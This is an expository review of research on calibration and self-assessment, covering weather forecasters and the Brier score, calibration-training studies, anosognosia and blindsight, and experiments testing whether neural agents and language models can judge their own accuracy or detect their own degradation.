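A client can test an expert without knowing much about the expert's training. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) studied 49 panels of specialists who estimated quantities the researchers could check and gave a range of uncertainty for each estimate. Some specialists did much better than others. To see whether this was luck, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers within each panel many times and compared the shuffled panels with the real ones. Differences like those in the real panels would occur by chance less than about once in a million times. Some specialists are therefore consistently better than their colleagues at giving estimates and saying how uncertain they are.

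This supports judging experts on their record, as Kahneman and Klein would expect if confidence alone is a poor guide. It does not test their two conditions, because shuffling answers within a panel does not compare fields with good feedback to fields with bad feedback. The better specialists may have had more chance to learn from their errors, or they may have been more careful about the width of their ranges.

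## Does feedback teach forecasters how accurate they are?

Weather forecasters get better feedback than almost any other experts. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow soon learns whether it rained, and by then she has made another forecast of the same kind. If feedback can teach people how accurate they are, it should have taught her. Although her forecast is about the weather, it also works as a confidence rating, because a 30% chance of rain means she is 70% sure that it will stay dry.

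### Rain as a test of calibration

American forecasters have issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). A number has an advantage over a phrase such as "rain likely", which two listeners may understand differently and which nobody can clearly prove wrong. Numerical forecasts can also be checked, as Diemer (1965) did in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting* by plotting the probabilities stated by forecasters in Salt Lake City against how often it rained. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the stated probability and the observed frequency would match at every probability.

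Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler made the best-known studies of such forecasts in the 1970s. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) reported three experiments in four American weather offices. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) reviewed both experiments and routine forecasts, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable (the meteorologists' word for well-calibrated) probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

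Forecasters can get more forecasts right without becoming better calibrated. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues reported in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978* that official temperature and rain forecasts gradually improved between 1973 and 1977, except that the percentage of correct rain forecasts fell in 1977 after rising sharply in 1976. That percentage does not show whether it rained on 30% of the days when forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain.

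Racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are also known for good calibration, according to *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024). Like weather forecasters, they learn the outcomes of their judgments quickly.

Weather forecasters benefit from the number of outcomes they see as well as the speed of feedback, because it takes many outcomes to reveal an error in a probability. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on days when the true chance of rain is 40%. After 50 such days, it will have rained on about 20 instead of the 15 she expected. She could put the difference down to luck, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 20 or more rainy days about one time in twelve. After 200 such days, it will have rained on about 80 instead of 60, a difference that luck would produce less than one time in 500. If she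 says 30% once or twice a week, she will have 200 cases in two to four years.

Someone who forecasts whole seasons for one place would need fifty years to make 200 forecasts. Forecasting for many places at once helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring regions tend to have warm winters at the same time. Wilks, a scientist at Cornell University, checked the American long-range outlooks for 1995 to 1998, which forecasters made by using their own judgment to reconcile several kinds of guidance. He found strong biases towards cool and dry weather. These forecasters were also meteorologists used to stating probabilities, so that habit is not enough to produce good calibration.

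### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Meteorologists often judge probability forecasts by the Brier score. Because it squares each error, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting exactly the probability she believes.

Suppose she believes the chance of rain is *p* but announces *f*. If it rains, her score for that day is (1 − *f*)², and if it stays dry, her score is *f*². The score she should expect is therefore

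*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Her announcement doesn't affect the first term on the right, which depends only on her belief. The second term is zero if she announces her true belief, and it grows as her announcement moves away from that belief in either direction. If she believes the chance is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Announcing either 90% to sound decisive or 50% to be safe gives 0.25, and announcing 100% gives 0.30.

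Some plausible scoring rules reward a forecaster for overstating her confidence. Suppose her employer used the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. If she still believed the chance was 70%, she would expect a score of 0.42 for announcing 70% and a lower, and so better, score of 0.30 for announcing 100%. She would do best to claim certainty whenever she thought one outcome more likely than the other, and the public could not learn from her forecasts how sure she was.

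The Brier score rewards a forecaster for reporting her belief honestly, but the belief may still be wrong. If it rains on only half the days when she honestly forecasts a 70% chance, her score will be poor, and she can find out why only by looking at her record.

### When errors in one direction cost more

The Brier score penalizes errors in either direction equally, but a forecaster's audience may not. Viewers who get soaked after a dry forecast tend to be angrier than those who carried an umbrella for nothing. Forecasters who respond to this will overstate the chance of rain, a tendency known as wet bias. Television forecasters have a reputation for it.

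The bias might be large under a different score. Suppose a television forecaster counts her squared error three times on rainy days and once on dry days. If she believes the chance of rain is *p*, her best forecast is 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*). She should therefore say 25% when she believes the chance is 10%, and 75% when she believes it is 50%. Her record would look badly calibrated, even though she might know the true chances perfectly. Showing her the record would not change her forecasts, because they already serve her purpose.

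Doctors who judge whether a patient has pneumonia face a similar imbalance, since missing the disease is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published 1981) reports that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia. But they were sensitive to which symptoms were more informative, and they seemed to account correctly for how common the disease was.

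These physicians had useful knowledge about their patients, but their probability estimates were too high. They may have raised their estimates out of caution, or they may have believed that pneumonia was more likely than it was. Feedback could correct a mistaken belief but would do little about deliberate caution, and we cannot tell from the overestimates alone which was the cause.

### A second year at Zierikzee

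In a field experiment in the Dutch town of Zierikzee, researchers scored working forecasters' probabilities for a year, showed the forecasters their results, and scored their probabilities for another year. Murphy and Daan (1984) compared the two years in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* and found that feedback helped.

Comparing one year with the next cannot isolate the effect of feedback. By the second year the forecasters had seen their results, but they had also practised stating probabilities for a year, and the weather itself may have been easier or harder to forecast. To separate these influences, researchers need to compare people who practise equally but receive different information, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory.

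### Learning in one session

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people far more practice than most experiments do. In each of eleven sessions, participants made 200 probability judgments about general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. After each session, they received a graph of their calibration and several scores, and discussed them with the researchers for five to ten minutes.

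The participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback, and the other ten sessions added little. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks that also involved stating probabilities, but not at all to two others.

Such rapid learning suggests that people picked up a simple correction, such as saying 75% when they felt like saying 90%. Engineers can correct a robot's confidence numbers in a similar way. Learning to recognise which answers were wrong would probably have taken longer and continued through the later sessions. A simple correction also fits the limited transfer between tasks, because one that suits one task may be too large or too small for another.

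Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared different kinds of feedback on forecasts of football games. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated. Others received feedback on how well their probabilities separated games with one outcome from games with the other. This feedback, which doesn't show forecasters how to tell winning teams from losing ones, did not improve their forecasts on any measure.

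Feedback can also help people who give ranges instead of probabilities. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, participants predicted ranges for future values in a series of numbers. Their ranges were too narrow at first but improved significantly after feedback.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, doubted whether training people to be calibrated was worthwhile. They argued that a forecaster who knows how every earlier event turned out should always expect to be calibrated, but one who doesn't know should expect it only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose a student is 70% sure that a certain king reigned in the twelfth century, and she must answer ten questions that all depend on this. She can honestly give each answer 70%, but she will get all ten right or all ten wrong, so her success rate cannot be 70%. If she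 learned the result after the first question, she would change her confidence in the other nine.

Poor calibration without feedback is therefore not always a sign of poor judgment. But this does not explain the improvement that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found, because it held across hundreds of general-knowledge questions, and a single mistaken belief is unlikely to have affected them all.

### Learning about one's record and learning about the subject

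Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether calibration and discrimination improve together. Discrimination, another name for the Brier score's resolution, is how well a person's probabilities separate true cases from false ones.

The 84 participants were students who knew little about art history. They saw 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance and Impressionism. Half of the slides were easy and half were hard, according to an earlier test with other students. The participants then split into three groups:

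- 29 of them each received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, chiefly about avoiding extreme probabilities.
- 30 attended a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, with a handout on which they took notes.
- 25 did an unrelated task.

Everyone then judged 100 new slides. Stone and Opel converted each probability into an answer and a confidence in that answer, to compare average confidence with the percentage of correct answers. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, in percentage points, and a higher discrimination score is better.

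| Group | Slides | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own record | Hard | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Own record | Easy | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Lecture | Hard | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Lecture | Easy | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Unrelated task | Hard | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Unrelated task | Easy | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

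Students who saw their own record became less overconfident on the hard slides, but their discrimination did not improve. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides without reducing overconfidence, and it increased overconfidence on the easy slides. The other results for the easy slides are less clear, because the group that did an unrelated task also improved a little, perhaps through practice.

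Adding overconfidence to the percentage of correct answers gives each group's average confidence. Before feedback, the students who would later see their records were about 75% confident on hard slides and 77% on easy ones, although they did far better on the easy ones. After feedback, these figures were about 69% and 72%. The students had lowered their confidence by similar amounts on both kinds of slide and still barely distinguished between them. In the lecture group, average confidence rose by about 15 points on both kinds of slide, to 90% or more. Accuracy rose almost as much on the hard slides, by about 14 points, but by only 7 on the easy ones, where the students had less left to learn.

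Each group seems to have made one general adjustment to its confidence. The students who saw their record learned that they should be less sure, while those who attended the lecture felt that they now knew about art. The lecture made students' probabilities more informative because they had become better at dating artworks. This isn't evidence that they had become better at judging their own accuracy for a given level of skill.

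Stone and Opel promised $20 to each of the three participants with the best overall accuracy, which may have affected everyone's confidence. A prize for the top few weakens the Brier score's incentive to report honest probabilities, since a mediocre participant is unlikely to win without luck, and extreme probabilities raise the chance of a lucky win. But all three groups were offered the same prize, so it does not explain why feedback and the lecture had different effects.

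Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988), whose study Stone and Opel discuss, found the opposite, that feedback on performance improved discrimination but not calibration. Participants could skip questions, and the researchers excluded the skipped ones, which made up more than a third of the total. Stone and Opel suggest that feedback may have led participants to use a wider variety of probabilities, which can raise a discrimination score without any gain in real ability. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Benson and Önkal, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, also found that calibration feedback had no effect on discrimination, so the evidence favours the view that feedback on one's record mainly improves calibration. People need to learn more about the subject itself to get better at separating true cases from false ones.

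Weather forecasters can use the same outcome to learn how well their probabilities match events and which conditions precede rain. If it rains after a forecaster gives a 30% chance, she can add that case to her record of how often it rains when she says 30%. She can also connect the rain with the clouds and pressure she observed beforehand. Forecasters' good calibration may therefore be easier to teach to other people than their forecasting skill.

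### Does calibration training only lower confidence?

If training works by lowering confidence, it should help people who are too sure of themselves and harm those who are too cautious. Kelly and Mandel tested a three-to-four-hour commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course gives people repeated quizzes with feedback. In one exercise, people choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning it on the spin of a wheel, with a chance equal to their stated confidence. Someone who says 80% but prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure, and should lower the number until the two bets seem equally good. People also imagine that their answer is wrong and explain why.

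Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. In one task, they judged statements true or false and rated their confidence. In the other, they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true population. They were overconfident about their ranges at first and much better calibrated afterwards. But on the true-or-false questions, they started out underconfident, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

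Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly made people less confident and did not improve their monitoring of their own judgments. The opposite results on the two tasks are good evidence for a general drop in confidence, because better monitoring should have raised confidence where it was too low. However, the researchers measured only the gap between average confidence and accuracy, not how well each analyst's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. All the analysts took the course, so the study also had no untrained group to show the effect of repeating the test.

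Organisers of geopolitical forecasting tournaments have also used training. Participants give probabilities for events such as the fall of a government by a certain date, and the organisers score them when the outcome is known. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2017 study by Moore and others in which training that included feedback on performance was associated with better calibration, mainly because forecasters became less overconfident. Feedback was only one part of the training, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from it. It also does not show whether the forecasters learned when to be sure or simply became more cautious.

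The difference matters for intelligence analysts, who usually get little feedback at work. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, which were underconfident overall. A course that lowers the confidence of underconfident analysts could make them worse calibrated at work, even if their scores on the course's quizzes improve.

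## Can competence and self-assessment come apart?

After some strokes, a person tries to lift a paralysed arm, sees that it hasn't moved, and still says it works. Doctors call this anosognosia for hemiplegia, meaning unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body. An analyst who sees her results can adjust her confidence to match them, but these patients do not adjust theirs. They also differ from overconfident novices, who misjudge a skill they never had, because they have lost an ability they used all their lives.

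### What patients say, and how doctors score it

*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes patients who say they can raise the paralysed arm, grasp an object, or even walk and climb stairs. When an attempt fails, they often still deny the problem, and some claim to have made the movement. The condition also fluctuates, so a patient may describe her paralysis correctly and deny it moments later. She may also admit that her hand is hard to move but insist that she manages daily life without trouble. Some patients recognise paralysis in the leg but not the arm, and the reverse is rarer.

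Doctors often use a four-point scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. It records how much prompting a patient needs before she acknowledges the paralysis:

| Score | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis |
|---|---|
| 0 | After a general question about her complaints |
| 1 | After a specific question about the strength of her limbs |
| 2 | Only after an examination demonstrates it |
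| 3 | Not even then |

Patients interviewed several times may learn the expected answers, so the scale can miss some cases. It can also underrate a patient's awareness if she does not mention the paralysis because pain bothers her more.

A newer test uses drawings of tasks that need both hands or both feet. Patients rate how well they could do each task, and researchers compare these ratings with a caregiver's. This is much like subtracting accuracy from mean confidence, with the caregiver's ratings used in place of accuracy. On this test, 40% of 33 patients with damage to the left side of the brain showed signs of anosognosia. Earlier research had linked the condition mainly to right-sided damage, perhaps partly because left-sided damage often impairs the language patients need for an interview.

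The best figures on how long anosognosia lasts come from Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*. They followed 58 patients with right-sided strokes and clear weakness of the left arm. Within three days of the stroke, 32% had anosognosia, falling to 18% after a week and 5% after six months. These figures may be low because the researchers left out patients who were too confused or agitated to test. Estimates from other studies range from 15% to 54%, depending on how and when researchers tested.

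### Is it denial?

In the 1950s, Weinstein and Kahn proposed that anosognosia, a lack of awareness of a disability such as a paralysed arm, was an unconscious defence against distress. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes their evidence, which came from interviews with patients' relatives and close associates. Before their illness, patients with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them.

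Vocat and colleagues list several facts that this account does not explain. Damage to nerves outside the brain can be just as disabling but almost never leads to anosognosia. A single patient may deny one disability and admit another. Stimulating the balance organs of the inner ear can briefly restore awareness, and it is hard to see why that would remove a motive for denial. Several later studies found no distinctive personality among the patients, and Vocat and colleagues found no link with optimism or mood.

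Emotion still affects patients' awareness of their paralysis. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2014), Besharati, Forkel and colleagues induced positive or negative emotions in patients with right-sided strokes, and only the negative emotions improved awareness. If anosognosia protected patients from distress, making them feel worse should have strengthened it, although a defence might also fail under greater distress. Nardone and colleagues found that words related to paralysis interfered with patients' performance on an attention test. This suggests that some information about the paralysis reaches them, but does not show that they suppress it because it is distressing.

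### Knowing in one way and not in another

Some patients who deny their paralysis stay in bed, as someone who knew about it would. Others admit they are paralysed but act as if they were not. An interviewer would count the first group as unaware and the second as aware, while an observer who watched only their behaviour would do the opposite.

Some patients judge their abilities more accurately after trying a movement, but others do not. Marcel and colleagues asked stroke patients how well they could do various tasks, both before and after they tried them. According to Vocat and colleagues' summary, patients with anosognosia typically overestimated themselves beforehand, as if they were judging from what they could do before the stroke. After the attempt, patients with left-sided damage usually corrected their estimates, while those with right-sided damage corrected them too little. Beccherle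 and colleagues call awareness that appears only during an attempt *emergent awareness*.

Patients can also understand a task but misjudge their own ability to do it. In another test, 73 patients with brain damage saw pairs of everyday tasks, one needing a single hand (combing one's hair) and the other needing both (folding a sheet of paper). The patients judged which task was harder in general as accurately as healthy people did, but 31% gave distorted answers when asked which would be harder for *them*.

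In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that a patient with severe anosognosia regained awareness of her paralysis when she watched a video of herself. Patients often recover without help in the first weeks, so one case could be a coincidence, but the change came as she watched. The video may have helped because a person watching a recording is not trying to move, so she has no fresh intention to mistake for a movement.

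### Mistaking an intention for a movement

According to a widely held account of movement, the brain sends commands to the muscles and also predicts what the movement will feel like. It then compares the prediction with the sensory feedback. A mismatch lets the person detect that something went wrong.

As the reaching experiments showed, the feeling of a movement is so imprecise that even healthy people should judge an unseen reach mostly from their aim. If a stroke destroys that feeling, a patient can judge only from what she planned to do, so she believes she reached for the cup because she meant to.

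Loss of feeling in the limb cannot be the whole explanation, because some patients who lose it remain aware of their paralysis, and because anosognosic patients can usually see that the arm has not moved. Anna Berti and colleagues therefore proposed that the stroke damages the brain's ability to compare predicted with actual movement, so the patient cannot tell moving from not moving. Kenneth Heilman proposed instead that the patient no longer forms an intention to move the arm. Without an intention, the brain makes no prediction, so a motionless arm causes no mismatch.

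Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, tested whether paralysed patients still plan the movements they cannot make. When blindfolded people draw straight lines with the right hand and circles with the left, the lines bulge into ovals, because the plan for one hand affects the other. Three patients with anosognosia tried this with a paralysed left hand. Their right-hand lines bulged about as much as those of ten healthy people who moved both hands. Five patients who knew they were paralysed did not show the effect, nor did two patients with *motor neglect*, who can move the left hand but tend not to use it.

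A patient could say that she was drawing circles just to please the examiner, but she would be unlikely to bend her lines for that reason. The result is good evidence against Heilman's account for these three patients, but weaker evidence that the plan causes the false belief. The aware patients knew they couldn't draw circles and may not have tried, so the belief that the arm works may instead have led the others to plan the movement.

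A broken comparison does not fully explain anosognosia, because a doctor can tell the patient about her paralysis and show it to her without persuading her. Vocat and colleagues found that loss of the sense of limb position best predicted anosognosia in the first three days after a stroke. At one week, disorientation and *spatial neglect*, a failure to attend to one side of space, were better predictors. Patients with both neglect and loss of position sense were more likely to have anosognosia than patients with only one. This fits the view that patients first have a misleading experience of the limb and then fail to check it.

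### Where the damage lies

In 2005, Berti and colleagues linked anosognosia to damage in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, while Karnath and colleagues linked it to damage in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain that helps register the state of the body. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Vocat and colleagues found that damage to the insula mattered most in the first three days, and that anosognosia that persisted after a week went with additional damage, including to the premotor cortex and to areas involved in memory and emotion.

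Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, compared brain scans from 95 stroke patients who were unaware of their paralysis (anosognosia) with scans from 79 who were aware of theirs. They estimated which areas each stroke had destroyed and which long-distance connections it had cut. Anosognosia involved three networks: one for planning and monitoring movement, one for emotion and memory, and one for noticing what is important. A model that combined the destroyed areas with the cut connections predicted anosognosia better than damage to any one network did.

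This finding complicates the case for intact planning. Berti and colleagues had noted that anosognosia usually spares the areas that form intentions to move, including the pre-supplementary motor area. Pacella and colleagues found that strokes often cut the connections to that area. Both findings may be right, because an area can survive but lose its connections. An area that looks intact on a scan may therefore not work normally.

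People also seem to monitor different abilities separately. In a study of 57 patients, *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, Jehkonen and colleagues found that ten were unaware of their spatial neglect but aware of their weak limbs, and two showed the reverse. Vocat and colleagues likewise found that anosognosia for paralysis was unrelated to how well patients predicted their performance on non-movement tasks. If people judged all their abilities with one general faculty, damage to it should have affected all of these judgments together.

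### Ability without confidence

Blindsight is close to the opposite of anosognosia. After damage to the main visual area of the brain, some people say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess what is there better than chance. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, had a man with blindsight bet on his guesses. He was right far more often than chance but often failed to bet high when he was right, so he won less than he could have.

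Suppose someone guesses correctly 70% of the time and bets either £1 or 50p on each guess, winning or losing the stake. Betting £1 every time earns 40p per guess on average, and betting 50p earns 20p, so he should always bet £1, even if he can't tell which guesses are more likely to be right. Low bets suggest that he does not know how good his guesses are, but they might also come from a dislike of losing. If a loss bothers him two and a half times as much as an equal win pleases him, he will prefer the small stake even if he knows his chances exactly. Low bets can thus reflect confidence bias.

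Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, can impair metacognitive efficiency on one kind of task and spare it on another. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven patients with such damage. The patients did as well as healthy people on a visual task and a memory task, but their metacognitive efficiency, measured by M-ratio, was low on the visual task and normal on the memory task. The size of the deficit is uncertain because there were so few patients and M-ratio is an unstable measure. But the normal M-ratio on the memory task makes it unlikely that the patients were just careless with confidence ratings.

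### An agent without its monitor

A programmer can delete exactly one part of a machine and run the same test again, whereas strokes rarely damage only one function. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did this with small neural networks that moved around a simulated grid, saw a blurred cue and reported which of two types it was. On some trials the agent also gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong. Lower confidence counted as opting out and scored zero.

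The agent had a shared memory, which Phua calls a workspace, and a *self-model*, a separate component that received information about the agent's internal state and the action it was about to take. Phua trained twenty copies and tested each with and without its self-model:

| | With self-model | Without self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AUROC2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Without the self-model, the agent's confidence stayed near 0.54 whether its answer was right or wrong. Phua compares this with blindsight. But 0.54 is above the betting threshold, so the agent would bet on practically every trial, unlike the man who bet too little. It would lose little by doing so, because at 88% correct, betting every time earns about 0.76 points per trial, while opting out of exactly the trials it would get wrong would earn 0.88.

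The result follows almost entirely from the design. Phua wired the agent so that its confidence came only from the self-model and its answers bypassed the self-model. Removing the self-model replaced its output with zeros, so the confidence signal had a constant input and had to be constant. The experiment shows that a machine can have separate parts for skill and self-assessment, but it is not evidence that brains, or machines not wired this way, are divided like that.

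In a second test, which comes closer to anosognosia, Phua disabled the workspace but left the self-model in place. AUROC2 fell to 0.49, about chance, yet the agent opted out on only 14% of trials, up from 4%. The intact self-model therefore responded only weakly to the loss of the workspace. If the agent was now guessing between two cues, though, it lost nothing on average by betting, and a monitor trained under different payoffs might have reacted more strongly. Engineers see a related failure in robots whose confidence stays high after a failed grasp.

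### Errors that a model encodes but does not report

Nobody designs a language model with a self-model, so any gap between what it can do and what it reports has to come from training. Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for such a gap by training simple classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was right. The classifiers used the model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers compared this with asking the model whether its answer was true. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, reports that for one model on one set of questions, their classifier had an AUROC2 of 0.85 and the model's own assessment had an AUROC2 of 0.74.

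The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from answers already marked right or wrong, while the model had no such practice at reporting. The classifiers also worked poorly on question sets they had not learned from. They may have picked up signs of error peculiar to one set, rather than a general sense of being wrong that the model has but fails to express. The finding shows that the model's report leaves out information that exists inside the network, but not that the model knows when it is wrong.

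It is tempting to conclude that a machine should always drop an answer that its self-assessment rejects. Agolli argues against this with an invented example. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions that a reliable outside critic has warned against, and only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. An internal signal leads the agent to keep 140 conclusions, of which 95 are sound. Its self-assessment has no access to this signal and relies on a different clue, from which it judges 920 of the 1,000 correctly. The two processes clash over 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects:

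| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, and approved by the self-assessment | 38 | 1 |
| Kept, but rejected by the self-assessment | 57 | 44 |

The self-assessment is right 92% of the time overall, but it is wrong on 57 of the 101 conclusions in dispute. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each unsound conclusion it keeps, it scores 50 by following its signal. It would score only 37 if it discarded everything the self-assessment rejected. Agolli's better policy is to keep the disputed conclusions and verify them before anyone relies on them.

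Agolli chose the numbers himself, and different ones would favour the self-assessment. He also points out that the existing experiments measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound, and that no study has shown a current system to be divided in the way his example requires. The example still shows that a monitor's overall record is a poor guide to whether its judgment should prevail in a disagreement.

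### Can a model tell that it has lost precision?

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tried to give language models a deficit that they might fail to detect. They used *quantization*, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. They reduced four models that normally use 16 bits per number to 8 or 4 bits, then asked the models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits they used.

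The 8-bit models answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit models more often reported being quantized, but the results varied so much between quantization methods that the researchers attributed the change to general deterioration. They then showed the models their own text, as a counterpart to the patient's video, but this did not help consistently either.

A classifier given only a model's text could identify whether the model was 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier that read the internal states was right almost every time from the first quantized layer onwards. Izawa and colleagues then trained a small add-on that let the models report their own precision with 100% accuracy. But it failed when they reduced precision by a method not used in training, with 8-bit models always answering "16-bit", because it had learned to recognise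 particular traces rather than reduced precision in general.

Izawa and colleagues acknowledge that anosognosia differs in that a stroke damages monitoring that used to work, whereas these models probably never had any for this purpose. There are two other differences. A patient with anosognosia has a large deficit, while an 8-bit model may have almost none to notice, because its text is nearly indistinguishable from the original's. Also, doctors ask patients whether they can lift an arm. Asking a model about bits per number is more like asking a patient which artery is blocked, which a person with normal awareness would answer badly.

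The video comparison is also loose. The patient who watched herself knew what a working arm looks like, but a model that sees one sample of its own writing has nothing to compare it with. When Izawa and colleagues trained models to compare several texts, the models could pick out the one written by a 4-bit model more than 85% of the time, but they could not identify it from a single text. A test closer to the doctor's question would ask the original model and its 4-bit version to predict which questions they will get wrong, and check whether the predictions worsen along with the scores.

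## What do language models do when given the animal tests?

A monkey in an opt-out test does best if it can tell which trials it is likely to fail, and a language model can face the same problem. In 2025, Ackerman adapted the animal tests for 17 models from six companies, released between February 2024 and August 2025. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### Answer, or pass to a teammate

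In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting the most questions right as a team. Before the game, the model sees whether the teammate got each of 50 other questions right. The teammate's accuracy replaces the small, certain reward, so a model should pass whenever it is less likely than the teammate to be right.

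Suppose the teammate is right 60% of the time. The model is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 30% of the other half, so it would also score 60% alone. If it passes only the half it is bad at to the teammate, the team scores 75%. If it passes questions at random, the team scores 60%.

Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in both multiple-choice and short-answer form, for a total of four question sets. Each model first answered every question with no option to pass, and these answers serve as forced trials. An animal might learn from its first attempt at a trial, but a model starts each conversation afresh, so Ackerman could compare its later decision whether to answer a question with its forced answer to the same question. The comparison is imperfect because when models chose to answer, their answers differed from their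 forced ones nearly 30% of the time.

### Setting aside questions that look hard

A model may decline a question because it looks hard, just as a monkey may skip any box of middling density. Ackerman therefore measured how closely the model's decisions to answer followed its earlier success after controlling for visible cues, including the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for the science questions, people's ratings of its difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The resulting partial correlation is 0 if the decisions have no remaining link with success and 1 if the link is perfect.

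Many models scored reliably above 0, but the highest score across the 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. At that score, earlier success explains about 9% of the variation in decisions that remains after accounting for the cues. Few models scored above 0 on all four sets. Newer models tended to score higher, and scores did not clearly differ between factual and reasoning questions.

Earlier success is a harsh standard for judging a model's decisions to pass, because a model can guess correctly without any internal sign that the answer is reliable. For models that reveal their probabilities, Ackerman also measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the multiple-choice options when it first answered. A model that put 97% on one option was much surer than one that put 25% on each of four. This measure of doubt was more strongly linked to passing than earlier success was,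 with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Visible cues often predicted the decisions at least as well, and some misled the models. For example, several models passed more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the cues that reliably predicted passing were associated with higher accuracy.

Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better with its teammate than the better of the two would have done alone. It gained 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its better member. Some of the shortfall came from a general bias toward answering or toward passing. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too often, while Grok 3 passed too often, even to a teammate who had got only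 5 of 50 questions right.

The models' explanations were less informative than their choices. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices, it estimated its accuracy on the 50 earlier questions at 22% in one reply and 64% in another. He had not told it which of its answers were right.

Ackerman also tried a simpler game with no teammate, closer to the animal version. A right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and passing earned nothing. The results were similar, but the models' decisions to answer or pass depended more on how hard the question would be for people in general.

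One objection to both games is that a model may pass simply because several possible answers compete and none dominates. Ackerman therefore had some of the better models first say only whether they would answer or pass, and showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The link between passing and doubt weakened but generally remained.

### Changing an answer without seeing it

Being confident in an answer differs from knowing what the answer will be. For example, a person can be sure that she knows a name without being able to say it. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what its answer would be. The model sees a question it has answered before, with its answer removed, and is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong. It must then give a different answer, and it can avoid repeating the first one if it can work out what it would have said.

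Some answers change whenever the wording around a question changes. Ackerman therefore compared the message that an answer was wrong with a neutral one, which said that the earlier answer had been lost and asked the model to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong, the increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, for a score of 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have.

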